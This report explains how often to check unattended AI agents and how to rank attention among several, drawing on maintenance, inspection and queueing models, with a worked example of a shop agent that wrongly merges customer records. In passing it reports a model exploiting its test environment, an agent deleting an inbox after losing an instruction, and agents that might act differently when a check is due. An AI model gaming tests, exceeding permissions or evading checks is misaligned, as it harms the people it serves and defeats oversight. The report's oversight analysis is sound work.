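# Leaving autonomous AI systems unsupervised: late checks, missed failures and the ranking of attention

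## What it means to leave an AI system running

An AI agent is a system, usually a language model with software around it, that uses tools such as a terminal, browser, mailbox or database to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text and waits for the next message, an agent takes an action, reads the result and chooses its next action, and may repeat this hundreds of times before it stops. The operator is the person or team that starts an agent and answers for what it does. An unattended run is any period when the agent works without a person watching, whether for a coffee break or a whole night. A problem that starts during an unattended run usually continues until the operator comes back.

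Software companies now sell unattended running as a feature. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, an engineer's guide to delegating work, gives examples from two products. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has commands for running sessions in the background (/background), repeating jobs (/loop) and scheduling them (/schedule). OpenAI's Codex has a feature called Automations. OpenAI has also proposed Symphony, a specification that gives every issue on a project board its own agent and workspace.

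A background session typically runs a single long task, such as moving a program to a newer version of its programming language, and the operator returns when it is finished. A scheduled agent may work for months, sorting the support inbox every morning or starting whenever a customer reports a bug. Because it has no final result to prompt the operator to return, somebody has to choose a check interval, the time between two looks at the same running system. Maintenance engineers have formulas for this. Osmani associates long single runs with drift away from the objective, and recurring work with stale prompts and unnoticed spending on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill.

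People leave agents alone because watching them uses up most of the time they save. Suppose a job takes a person three hours and an agent one. If an operator reads and approves every command, the job may take two and a half hours, which saves only half an hour. An operator who spends ten minutes on the instructions and twenty checking the result saves two and a half hours, and can let the agent run at night. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, quotes the consultant Breeanna Whitehead on people who "micromanage every output and wonder why AI feels like more work instead of less". Whitehead says others trust their agents too much and end up cleaning up the mess. Operators who approve every command may also stop reviewing them carefully. Osmani describes a fatigue in which every request to proceed feels the same, whatever it would permit.

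Leaving one agent alone also frees the operator to start a second and a third. The operator then has to triage, or decide which system gets attention first. Another concern is fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise before their performance falls below an accepted level. Osmani estimates that each extra agent starts to require more human effort at "a few" agents, though he also thinks some teams may already run hundreds or thousands.

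### How long a task an agent can take on

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the usual measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against human time. The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. In that paper, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes.

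By May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached the top of the scale, completing some tasks that take skilled people roughly 16 hours (Faster, Please!, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*). METR regards readings above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it was then using. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at work that needs judgment than at coding.

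Time horizons are measured in hours of human work, but people regularly mistake them for running times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against this reading. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person two working days might take an agent an evening. People also mistake long runs for long tasks. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An agent that answers support mail for half a year is therefore doing short tasks, and its time horizon doesn't limit how long it stays unattended.

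An operator about to go to bed also wants a success rate above 50%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam reads METR's chart as showing that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon drops to four hours at 80% success. His estimates for real research work inside AI companies are far shorter, at about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. He is arguing a case, and the OpenAI figure includes his own upward correction for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks. Still, OpenAI's own figures also suggest a shorter horizon for real research. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents had a 46% success rate on research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and 35% on those that would take four to eight. Unlike most office work, METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. Cheating also makes the scores harder to interpret.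 When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model exploited the test environment so often that its time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

### The five moments of a failure

A long run can easily contain a failure. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer whom Goldman interviewed, gives the example of a system that gets 95% of steps right on a 20-step task. If the errors are independent and no later step repairs an earlier one, the chance of a run with no errors is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. This estimate is pessimistic because agents do sometimes catch their own mistakes. It also doesn't account for how long a mistake lasts.

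In an invented example, a small online shop has a customer database full of duplicates. At 22:00 on a Tuesday, the owner tells an agent to merge them, update loyalty points along the way, and then e-mail the affected customers a statement of their points and past orders. The owner then goes home. For about an hour, the agent correctly merges records that share an e-mail address. With many apparent duplicates left, it starts merging records that share a surname and a postcode, which combines relatives, such as spouses or parents and their adult children, into a single customer.

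| Clock | Moment | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 23:10 | The failure begins | The agent loosens its matching rule |
| 23:40 | A sign appears | The log shows merges running at five times the earlier rate |
| 08:15 | Someone notices | The owner opens a complaint from a woman whose statement lists her mother's orders |
| 10:05 | Someone understands | The owner compares the records with a backup and works out the rule |
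| 10:20 | Someone stops it | The owner shuts down the agent and its outgoing mail |

Detection delay is the time from the start of a failure to the moment someone able to act knows of it. In this case it was nine hours and five minutes. There was nothing to see for the first half hour, and for the remaining eight hours and thirty-five minutes the sign was in a file that nobody was reading. The owner then needed 110 minutes to find the cause and 15 to act on it. The delay would have been longer if the complaint had gone to a temp with no authority over the database.

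The owner checked once before the complaint, at 07:30. The agent reported in its summary that it had merged the duplicates and that the statements were on their way, which seemed fine. Osmani calls the habit of accepting an agent's account of its work instead of reviewing the work "summary substitution". Frequent checks don't help if they are too shallow to find anything.

A hidden failure gives no sign in normal running, so people find it only by looking for it. For example, an agent that scans a company's servers for intruders each night might lose access to half of them and raise no alarm, just as it would after scanning them all and finding no intruders.

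### What the delay costs

The most obvious problem is that harm accumulates. A failed system has a loss rate, the harm it does per hour until someone stops or repairs it. Say the shop's agent makes 200 wrong merges an hour until it finishes merging at 03:10, then sends 100 statements an hour to the wrong person. Someone checking at midnight would have found about 170 wrong merges and no misdirected statements. By 07:30 there were 800 wrong merges and about 430 misdirected statements. Because the person who looked then was careless, roughly 280 more statements went out by 10:20, bringing the total to about 720.

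Meanwhile, the agent had calculated loyalty points from the wrongly merged records and written the statements from those points. From early morning, the checkout was booking new purchases to records that each combined more than one customer. At midnight, the owner could have restored Tuesday evening's backup and lost almost nothing. By mid-morning, restoring it would erase a few hours of genuine orders, so the owner has to separate the records by hand, starting with the oldest error.

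Evidence can also disappear before anyone checks. The shop's server overwrites its detailed log after eight hours. It overwrote the entry for the new matching rule at 07:10, twenty minutes before the owner sat down, which is why finding the cause took most of two hours. The jump in merges stayed readable until 07:40, but it was one line among thousands of routine ones, and an owner with no reason to search would probably have scrolled past it.

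An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect after discovering it. The shop can restore the separate customers from its backup, but it cannot remove 720 order histories from other people's inboxes. The harm from delay therefore jumps at particular moments. The shop's position worsened steadily between midnight and 03:00 but was still repairable until the first statement went out at 03:10, when part of the damage became permanent. Osmani recommends that operators ask two questions before trusting an agent with more: how quickly will they know they are wrong, and how cleanly can they undo what the agent has done? The shop was slow to detect the error and could not fully undo it.

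### Watching, reviewing and setting limits

Live monitoring means watching an agent while it acts, early enough to stop it. A person can do this, or a software monitor (often another AI model) can read the agent's record and raise alerts. An alert at 23:40, loud enough to wake the owner, could have ended the shop's failure before midnight, provided someone was willing to get up. Goldman found that early users of always-on agents had become vigilant in a new way, checking logs and stepping in. She also repeats an investor's story about a friend who left a party early to get back to his agents.

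After-the-fact review means reading the record of a run once the agent has acted. It is less demanding because the operator can do it at a convenient hour, and it may be enough for a draft report or a code change that waits for approval. In the shop, even a careful review by the owner comes too late to stop the mail.

Limits set in advance work even while everyone is asleep. Osmani recommends writing a contract before each run that covers, among other things, the scope, the permissions, a measurable stopping condition, a budget of time and tokens, and who gets involved when something goes wrong. If the shop's agent had been allowed to draft statements but not send them, the irreversible part of the damage would not have happened before the owner checked, whether at 07:30 or at noon. But someone must foresee the right limit, and a cap on spending would not have helped here. The limit must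 also be enforced outside the agent's own instructions. Goldman reports that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had told her agent to ask before acting, but it lost the instruction and deleted her inbox.

How much of each arrangement a job needs depends more on how well its operator can check and reverse the work than on how important the job sounds. In Osmani's example, an agent rewriting a payment system with strong tests and a clean way to undo the changes can be given more autonomy than an agent writing documentation when nobody has settled what the correct text would be.

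### Upkeep of standing agents

A standing agent needs maintenance, which here means keeping its instructions, permissions, tests, credentials and connected software up to date. Suppose the shop repairs its database, corrects the merging rule and has the agent run the merge every week. By spring the instructions still mention a loyalty scheme that the shop has closed. The agent still has permission to delete records, which the owner granted for one clean-up in January. The tests pass every week because they look for duplicates in the old address format, which new addresses no longer use. The password for the mail service expires. Then the company behind the checkout software renames a field, and the agent reads every customer's postcode as blank.

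Problems can develop even if the agent's code and model have not changed. An expired password may at least produce an error message, if the job passes errors on to anyone. Outdated tests are worse because they keep reporting success, and a leftover permission does no harm until the agent makes a mistake with it. Someone has to check for these problems while the job still appears to work, which is easy to put off, particularly once the person who set it up has moved on.

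## Models of how often to check a running system

Someone running an agent has to decide how often to check it. Each check takes time, but a failure can do harm for longer when checks are further apart. The simplest model expresses both as costs in dollars per hour and finds the interval between checks that minimizes their sum.

Suppose failures begin at random, at an average rate of λ (lambda) per hour, and each one costs L dollars per hour, its loss rate, until the operator finds it. A check costs c dollars, always reveals a failure, and comes every T hours. A failure is as likely to begin just after a check as just before one, so the mean detection delay is T/2 and the mean cost of a failure is LT/2. With λ failures an hour, that comes to λLT/2 per hour. The checks themselves cost c/T per hour. The total is

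C(T) = c/T + λLT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The slope, −c/T² + λL/2, is zero at

T* = √(2c/(λL))

which is the best interval. At that point the operator loses exactly as much to checking as to failures.

Suppose a check costs $10, or ten minutes for someone paid $60 an hour, and an agent fails once every 50 hours on average, so λ is 0.02. If a failure costs $100 an hour, T* is √10, or about 3.2 hours, and the total cost is about $6.30 an hour. If a failure costs $10,000 an hour, T* drops to about 19 minutes and the total cost rises to about $63 an hour. At that rate, ten-minute checks take up more than half of the operator's day, so the agent is barely unattended.

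| Check interval | Cost per hour if L = $100 | Cost per hour if L = $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | $30 | $63 |
| 1 hour | $11 | $110 |
| 3 hours 10 minutes | $6.30 | $320 |
| 8 hours | $9.25 | $801 |

Small mistakes in the interval add little to the total. Checking twice as often as the best interval, or half as often, raises the total by 25%. Because of the square root, an operator can misjudge λ or L by a factor of four and still be within that 25%. Misjudging either by a factor of 100 makes the interval wrong by a factor of ten and the total about five times its minimum.

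The time needed to understand a failure and stop it increases the total loss but doesn't change the best interval between checks. In the shop, the owner took two hours and five minutes between the complaint and the shutdown, and would have needed about as long after any check that found the problem.

### Changing the assumptions

The formula assumes that λT, the expected number of failures between two checks, is small. In the $100 example it is 0.06. At longer intervals the formula overstates the loss, because a system that has already failed cannot fail again until someone repairs it. The exact expected number of failed hours in an interval is T − (1 − e^(−λT))/λ. With a check once a day, that gives 4.9 hours where the simple formula gives 5.8. With a check every 100 hours, it gives 57 hours where the simple formula counts all 100. (If several failures can run side by side, each with its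 own losses, the simple version is right at any interval.)

It also assumes that every check finds whatever is wrong. If each check instead has an independent probability r of catching an existing failure, the mean delay becomes T(1/r − 1/2). When r is one half, this is three times as long as with perfect checks, and the best interval in the $100 example shrinks from 3.2 hours to 1.8. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because the shop's owner could have read one of the agent's summaries every hour and missed the problem every time.

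Harm can also speed up, as it did in the shop once other records came to depend on the wrong merges. If a failure that lasts d hours costs ad² dollars, the average over an interval is aT²/3, the total cost per hour is c/T + λaT²/3, and the best interval satisfies

T*³ = 3c/(2λa)

If a is $100, a failure costs $100 when the operator finds it after one hour and $10,000 after ten. The best interval between checks is then just under two hours. The gap between accelerating and steady harm is largest when checks are too far apart. With a check every 12 hours, the operator's total cost is about $97 an hour if harm accelerates, compared with about $13 if it stays at $100 for each hour a failure goes unnoticed.

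Some failures do all their harm in seconds. If each costs a fixed H dollars before anyone could react, the total cost is c/T + λH, and the second term does not depend on the interval T. In one case described later in this report, an agent deleted a database in nine seconds, so checking every minute would not have saved it. The operator can only make such failures rarer or smaller, by withholding permissions or requiring approval first.

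Some failures cause harm that is neither steady nor instant, but runs at L dollars an hour and is complete after m hours. If there are λ failures an hour on average, checks reduce the total cost only if each one costs less than λLm²/2, and the best interval between them is then shorter than m hours. For a failure that happens about once every 50 hours, costs $10,000 an hour and finishes in six minutes, the threshold is $1. A ten-minute look by a person is far too expensive, but a software monitor that reads the log every two minutes for a few cents per check may be worth having.

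### Regular or random checks

If the operator checks at random moments, with the same chance of a check in every minute, nobody can predict the next check, but the mean detection delay doubles from T/2 to T for the same number of checks. The delay is longer because random checks leave some long gaps and some short ones, and a failure is more likely to start in a long gap. In the $100 example, the cheapest random schedule averages one check every 2.2 hours and costs $8.90 an hour, about 41% more than regular checks.

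Random timing can be worthwhile when the party under inspection can respond to the schedule. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, studied a firm that benefits from a reputation for quality and a regulator who can learn the true quality only through costly inspections. Inspections inform the regulator and, because the results affect the firm's reputation, give the firm a reason to make an effort. Periodic reviews are best when the regulator mainly wants information, but when the main concern is the firm's effort, the best policy is random inspection with a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of an inspection tomorrow is the same however long ago the last one was. A firm that has just passed an annual review knows it can slack off for months, while under the random policy the next inspection could come at any time. A 2018 working version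 of the paper describes implementing the random policy by keeping one list of recently inspected firms and another of the rest, and choosing firms to inspect at random from the second.

Even when the inspected party responds to inspections, random inspection isn't always better. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball, 2023) models a worker on a long project who can secretly shirk and loses the job if an inspection shows it. Periodic inspections are best if the worker's effort mainly speeds up a breakthrough, and random ones are best if it mainly prevents a breakdown. Looking after a running system resembles the second case. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) lets the inspected party report its own violations, and finds that the inspector gets the most compliance from a predictable cycle of inspections, which it suspends while the party admits to being out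 of compliance.

All three models are about people or firms that weigh future consequences. An AI agent that misreads a postcode field does so whether or not a check is due, and regular checks are cheaper for such failures. Random checks make sense if an agent behaves differently when it can tell a check is coming, or if the checks are on a contractor who is supposed to review the agent's work.

A regular schedule can also miss failures that nobody intended to hide. A job that breaks at 02:00 every night and recovers by 06:00 looks fine at every 09:00 check. One remedy is to divide the day into equal slots and check once at a random moment in each. This raises the mean delay between a failure and the next check only slightly, from 6/12 of a slot with fixed check times to 7/12, and no gap between checks can be longer than two slots.

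### Finding a defect before it becomes a failure

In the models described so far, a system is either working or failed. But many machines keep running for some time with a defect that an inspector could see. A. Christer introduced a model of this period for buildings in 1976, and Christer and Waller (1984) extended it to factories in *Delay Time Models of Industrial Inspection Maintenance Problems*. Wang's textbook chapter on the method, *Delay Time Modelling*, defines a defect's delay time as the time from when an inspection could first reasonably have revealed it to the breakdown it causes. Detection delay, by contrast, begins only when the system fails. An inspection during the delay time can prevent the breakdown.

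The basic formula follows from one observation. If a defect appears with s hours to go until the next inspection, it causes a breakdown only if its delay time is shorter than s. Call the probability of that F(s). When defects appear at a constant rate λ and inspections find all of them, the expected number of breakdowns between two inspections is

λ × ∫F(s) ds, taken from 0 to T

The downtime per day is the expected number of breakdowns in an inspection cycle multiplied by the downtime per breakdown, plus the downtime for the inspection, all divided by the length of the cycle in days. The maintenance manager can then choose the time between inspections that minimises it.

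In Wang's worked example, a plant develops two defects a day, with an average delay time of about 33 days. Each breakdown or inspection stops the plant for 30 minutes, and an inspection finds 70% of the defects present. Without inspections, the plant would lose an hour a day. Wang recommends inspecting weekly, but by his formula any interval from four days to a week keeps downtime between 13 and 15 minutes a day. He also reports that almost none of his and his colleagues' case studies supported the assumption of perfect inspections.

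Delay time depends on the inspector as well as the defect. Wang gives the example of a car exhaust that falls off because its bracket has rusted through. The driver gets practically no warning, since drivers don't look under the car, but a mechanic might have seen the rust weeks or months earlier. Operators of agents differ in the same way. In the shop, somebody reading the log had three and a half hours, from 23:40 to 03:10, to prevent the irreversible part, while somebody reading only the agent's summaries had no warning.

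Reliability engineers use a simpler rule for the same situation. The P-F interval is the time from a detectable sign of failure (the potential failure) to the loss of function (the functional failure), and they require inspections to be closer together than that. *JAP(D) 100C-22* (2011), a maintenance guide from the UK Ministry of Defence, sets the limit at the shortest likely P-F interval, or half of it where a failure would endanger people. NAVAIR, the US Navy's command for aircraft, writes the rule as I = PF/n, where I is the time between inspections, PF is the P-F interval, and n is the number of inspections within it, which should be at least one. In NAVAIR's example, three items of the same type have P-F intervals of 700, 920 and 650 hours. Under its guide, an engineer would use the shortest, 650 hours, for a failure that threatens safety.

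Inspecting twice within the warning time protects against one careless inspection. If each inspection finds 70% of defects, one misses 30% and two independent ones together miss 9%. Halving the interval between inspections also leaves at least half of the warning time for a response if the first inspection finds the sign. By this rule, the shop's owner should have read the log at least every three and a half hours, and preferably every hour and three quarters, while the agent could send mail.

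The P-F rule needs no estimate of λ because, as NAVAIR's guide explains, the interval depends on how fast a failure progresses once it has begun, not on how often failures happen. This makes the rule attractive for agents, whose failure rates are hard to know, but it requires a warning sign that appears reliably and early enough. Wang objects that the rule treats the warning time as constant when it varies. Planning around the shortest likely warning time only partly solves this problem, because an operator who has seen an agent fail five times has probably not seen the fastest failure possible.

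The models also assume a constant failure rate. According to *JAP(D) 100C-22*, research on airliners in the 1970s found that as many as 65% of failures followed a pattern with many early failures and then a constant or slowly rising rate. Fewer than one in ten fitted either of the two patterns with a distinct wear-out age. If agents are at all similar, operators should check more often after starting one or changing its model, instructions or tools. Under the basic formula, quadrupling the failure rate halves the best interval between checks.

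### Testing a monitor that may have stopped working

People may eventually notice a broken agent, but the breakdown of an automatic monitor is often a hidden failure. Engineers test fire detectors and relief valves on a schedule for the same reason. The older inspection model of Barlow and Proschan (1965) applies here, since it assumes that a failure stays unknown until the next check. Wang considers this model unrealistic for most machinery, because people notice when a machine stops, but right for equipment such as fire extinguishers.

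The test interval follows from the share of time that the safeguard may be out of action. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, lecture slides on safety systems, calculate this share by averaging the probability that the device has already failed over the whole test interval. If the interval is short compared with the mean time between failures, the probability rises almost in a straight line from zero, and the average is half its final value, or the test interval divided by twice the mean time between failures. Turning this around gives the rule that maintenance software company Tractian's *Failure Finding Interval (FFI)* states as a formula:

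test interval = 2 × tolerated unavailability × mean time between failures

If an automatic monitor fails silently once in 1,000 hours on average, and the operator can accept having no working monitor 1% of the time, the interval between tests is 2 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 20 hours. A useful test would insert a record of a forbidden action into the monitor's input and confirm that the alert reaches a person's phone. Checking only that the monitor's process is still running would miss an expired password for the alert service.

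The 1% is a long-run average, so it is a poor guide to how long any particular outage lasts. A monitor that fails just after a test stays down for almost 20 hours, and the mean outage is about 10 hours.

The operator can choose the 1% by deciding how often the agent may fail while the monitor is down. If the agent fails once in 50 hours, 1% unavailability means one unmonitored failure in 5,000 hours. An operator who wants no more than one in 10,000 hours has to halve the unavailability to 0.5% and test every ten hours. The operator can instead weigh the cost of tests against the cost of unmonitored failures. If a test costs $5 and an unmonitored failure costs $10,000, each hour without a monitor costs 0.02 × $10,000 = $200 on average, and the basic formula gives a test every seven hours. Bentley's *Calculating a Failure-Finding Interval for an RCM2 Analysis*, a software manual, offers a choice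 of formulas, including one for the lowest cost.

Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the agent and the monitor fail independently. They may share a server, a language model or a password, and the case reports below include monitors that were switched off when they were needed. In such cases the true rate of unmonitored failures can be far higher than one in 5,000 hours, and the remedy is to separate the monitor from the agent as well as to test more often.

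### Looking in order to correct the course

An operator may also look at an agent that hasn't failed, to check its progress and adjust its instructions. Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer who studied how people supervise machines, published a paper in 1970 on how long a supervisor should wait between samples of a process. In his model, the supervisor resets the controls after every sample, using the best information available, and then leaves them alone while that information goes out of date.

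Sheridan's method, called preposterior analysis, comes from Bayesian decision theory. Before taking a sample, the supervisor lists the readings it might produce, works out the best control settings for each, and averages the resulting payoffs, weighted by each reading's probability. The sample's value is the difference between this average and the expected payoff of acting without the sample. The supervisor repeats the calculation for different waiting times and chooses the one with the highest expected payoff after subtracting the cost of sampling.

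The basic formula can also apply when a system drifts gradually instead of failing. Suppose an agent that answers support mail drifts from the tone and refund policy the operator wants, and each hour of drift costs the operator $2 more than the hour before until the operator corrects it. The average loss over an interval of T hours is 2T/2 dollars per hour, as in the first example, where λL was also 2, so the best interval is again 3.2 hours. If the drift levels off, the operator's knowledge eventually becomes as stale as it can get, and the hourly loss stops rising. If checks are expensive, the best choice may then be never to check.

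People don't necessarily follow such a schedule. Sheridan and Rouse had participants predict a randomly wandering signal at their own pace and compared their performance with the optimal strategy. Participants were consistently reluctant to choose long prediction intervals, even when the optimal strategy called for them. This is weak evidence that operators check agents too often, because the participants only had to predict a signal, while operators have other work to do.

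### Taking back control after an error

Most of the models above assume that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. That assumption is doubtful for language-model agents. An agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and then misread the output of that edit. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) model this possibility in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, where a supervisor decides when to pass control of a single project from a person to an AI or back.

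The model uses a Hawkes process, which is a way to describe events that come in clusters, such as earthquakes and their aftershocks. Errors have a baseline rate, and every error adds an amount to the current rate that fades with time:

rate now = baseline + the remaining contributions of all earlier errors

Yan and colleagues distinguish state errors, such as a false belief about the project, from action errors, such as a command that cannot work. Each kind can raise the rate of the other. While the AI has control, running costs are low and only a weak automatic safeguard operates. While the person has control, AI suggestions still enter the work, but the person chooses how much effort to put into checking. This effort weakens the after-effects of errors, but the baseline errors remain. The supervisor tries to maximise the value of the project minus the costs of running it, checking it, handing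 over control and letting its quality fluctuate. The supervisor chooses how urgently to seek a handover but not its exact moment, so the model doesn't cover an emergency stop.

Yan and colleagues used reinforcement learning in a simulator to train a policy for this problem. The policy receives a running memory of past errors that gives more weight to recent ones. They tested it on 4,096 simulated projects from each starting point. The scores have no natural unit, and higher is better.

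| Policy | AI starts in control | Human starts in control |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate optimum with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Learned policy with memory of error timing | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned policy without that memory | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| No handovers | −98.1 | −96.0 |

The learned policy with memory beats both fixed arrangements. When the project starts with the person in charge, the learned policy without memory does worse than leaving the person in charge throughout. Adding memory didn't help with two other learning methods, so the benefit may depend on the training procedure.

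In a typical run, taking over becomes more urgent after errors, and during a quiet spell under human control the person checks less and becomes more willing to hand back control. The amount of supervision that is worthwhile depends heavily on how strong the after-effects are. When the AI starts in control, the human is in control 0.9% of the time if the after-effects are half as strong as in the standard setting, 46% in the standard setting and 74% if they are one and a half times as strong. Raising the fixed part of the cost of human time from 75% to 125% of its standard level cuts the human share from 76% to 14% and raises the average number of errors from 5.1 to 6.2.

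All of this happens in a simulator whose designers specified that checking works. But Yan and colleagues also used real records to test whether earlier errors help predict later ones. They compared two statistical models that had the same information about the context, such as the repository or the task, except that one also had the history of errors in the run.

Their main dataset, AgentLogs, contains sessions of coding agents on GitHub. They identified 161 errors in 163 sessions from five repositories, fitted both models on the earlier tasks, and tested them on 78 later sessions with 52 errors. The model that used the history predicted the timing of errors better, by 10 units of log likelihood (90% interval 3 to 18). This is a modest improvement, a factor of about 1.2 in likelihood per error. The second dataset, ODCV-Bench, covers 950 runs of 12 models on tasks where the goal conflicts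 with a constraint. In these runs, 270 of 9,017 decisions contained a failure such as a malformed command, and the history again improved prediction.

The evidence is limited. Only 23 of the 52 test errors in AgentLogs came after an earlier error in the same session, and on a previous, smaller test set the 95% interval for the improvement included zero. The labels are provisional, and Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. Errors may also cluster because some tasks are hard, not because one error causes the next. Either way, an operator can treat an error as a warning in deciding when to look again. But a takeover is less valuable if the task is just hard, because correcting the first error won't prevent the others.

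The model also assumes that the supervisor learns of every error as it happens. Yan and colleagues leave detection delay for future work, but note that delays could let errors accumulate before anyone takes over, which may make sustained supervision more valuable. So their policy is closer to live monitoring than to checking the system the next morning. An operator who finds an error can still use the basic formula to decide when to check again. If the failure rate is temporarily four times its usual level, the formula halves the usual interval before the next check.

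### What nobody has measured

An operator can easily estimate how long a check takes by timing a few, but there are no good measurements of λ or L for AI agents.

Estimates of λ from AgentLogs depend heavily on whether idle time is counted. The 161 errors occurred over 1,438,589 minutes, or one error in about 149 hours. But those minutes include idle time, because they cover each session from creation to completion, an average of six days. In the example that Yan and colleagues describe in detail, the agent made its two errors within the first nine minutes. If the agents actually worked for half an hour per session, a figure assumed here for illustration, the rate would be about two errors per working hour, roughly 300 times higher. With a $10 check and a loss of $100 an hour, the first rate implies a check every five and a half hours and the second a check every 19 minutes. Many of the errors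 also did no lasting harm, such as an attempt to read a file at the wrong path.

METR's time horizons don't provide a failure rate per hour of running time. They measure tasks by how long humans take to do them, so a 50% horizon of 16 hours converts, assuming a constant failure rate, to about 0.04 failures per hour of human work. A failed test task may also just be unfinished, and the score doesn't show when the failure began or whether it would have continued to do damage.

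An operator can at least use experience to set an upper bound on λ. After n hours without a failure, the operator can be roughly 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. For example, 300 hours without a failure support a rate below 0.01 per hour, provided that somebody checked the work well enough to know there were no failures.

The loss rate, L, is harder to estimate because it depends as much on the job as on the agent. The same wrong merge costs almost nothing in a test copy of the shop's database and a great deal in the live one with outgoing mail switched on. Averages from other companies would be of little use even if they existed, and a few very expensive failures could dominate them. But operators can limit L instead of estimating it. If the shop's mail server accepts at most 20 statements an hour from the agent, an overnight failure can misdirect no more than that, and the owner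 has a number to use in the formula.

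## Models of which system to attend to first

The formulas for check intervals assume that each agent has its own operator. When one person runs ten agents, three may need help at once, and a long repair can use up the time for the next round of checks. The operator then has to choose which agent to attend to first, and must do so more often with every agent added.

### How many agents one person can look after

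Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, work out a limit for robots from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again. Each robot takes up a share of the person's time equal to the interaction time divided by the sum of the two, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

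fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each agent works alone for 45 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, the fan-out is 10, meaning one operator can manage ten agents. The operator spends five minutes on each of the other nine while the tenth works alone for 45 minutes.

Interaction time includes picking an agent, working out what it has been doing, deciding what it should do next and putting that into words. Olsen and Goodrich think that regaining context probably limits fan-out more than anything else, and they expect it to take longer as the number of robots grows. One extra minute spent on it reduces the fan-out in the example from 10 to 8.5. More autonomy doesn't help if the agent takes too long to brief. An agent that runs for 90 minutes after a 15-minute briefing has a fan-out of only 7. Neglect time can also rise simply because a slower agent takes longer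 to reach the point where it needs help.

Much of a person's interaction with robots is thinking, which is hard to time. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, instead measure how long robots stay active and how many a person can operate, then use the fan-out equation to calculate interaction effort. According to Olsen and Goodrich, one way to measure fan-out directly is to give a person more robots than they can handle and count at intervals how many are working acceptably. An operator of AI agents could take the same count from session logs.

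### When agents stop at random

The formula is exact only if the agents need help one after another, with no gaps or overlaps. Real agents stop at irregular times. The standard queueing model for this has one repairer serving a fixed number of machines. Suppose that the ten agents still run for 45 minutes and need five minutes of attention on average, but that both times follow exponential distributions. A running agent is then equally likely to stop in the next minute, however long it has already run.

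When n agents are stopped, the other 10 − n produce new stops at a rate of (10 − n)/45 per minute, and the operator restarts agents at a rate of 1/5 per minute. Over a long period, the number of stopped agents rises from n to n + 1 as often as it falls back. If P(n) is the share of time with n agents stopped, this gives

P(n + 1) = P(n) × (10 − n)/9

All the shares add up to one, so P(0) is about 0.17. The operator has nothing to do 17% of the time, yet on average 2.5 of the ten agents stand stopped, and each waits about ten minutes before attention begins. The idle time and the queues come from the same bunching of stops. The same calculation for other numbers of agents gives:

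| Agents | Running on average | Mean wait before attention | Operator busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 | 3 minutes | 48% |
| 7 | 5.7 | 5 minutes | 64% |
| 10 | 7.5 | 10 minutes | 83% |
| 15 | 8.8 | 27 minutes | 98% |

The operator cannot keep more than nine agents running on average, however many there are, because twelve restarts an hour, each followed by 45 minutes of running, give nine hours of running per hour. Going from nine agents to ten adds, on average, about half an agent running and half an agent waiting for a restart. The tenth is worth having only if an hour of running earns at least about as much as an hour of waiting costs. Waiting may cost very little if the agent has paused with a question, but far more than the agent ever earns if it has failed and keeps sending mail.

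Exponential times are a rough assumption. If agents stop at more regular intervals, the waits are shorter. If the agents depend on the same service and that service goes down, all ten stop together and the last one waits 45 minutes.

### Waits that nobody notices

The repairer in this model sees every stop as soon as it happens. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped that assumption for military drones. They distinguish three kinds of waiting. A drone waits in a queue while the operator deals with another one, and it waits during the interaction itself while the operator thinks. It also waits when the operator has lost track of the situation and doesn't realise that it needs help. They count the thinking as part of the interaction time and add the other two:

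fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + queueing time + unnoticed time) + 1

When an agent fails, the unnoticed time is the detection delay. Suppose the operator of the ten agents is in meetings and takes 15 minutes on average to notice that one has stopped. Even with no queue, the fan-out drops from 10 to 45/20 + 1, or about 3. Halving the interaction time would raise it only to 3.6, while an alert that cut the unnoticed time to one minute would raise it to 8.5. In a simulation with 12 participants, Cummings and Mitchell found that including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, and that unnoticed problems accounted for most of the waiting.

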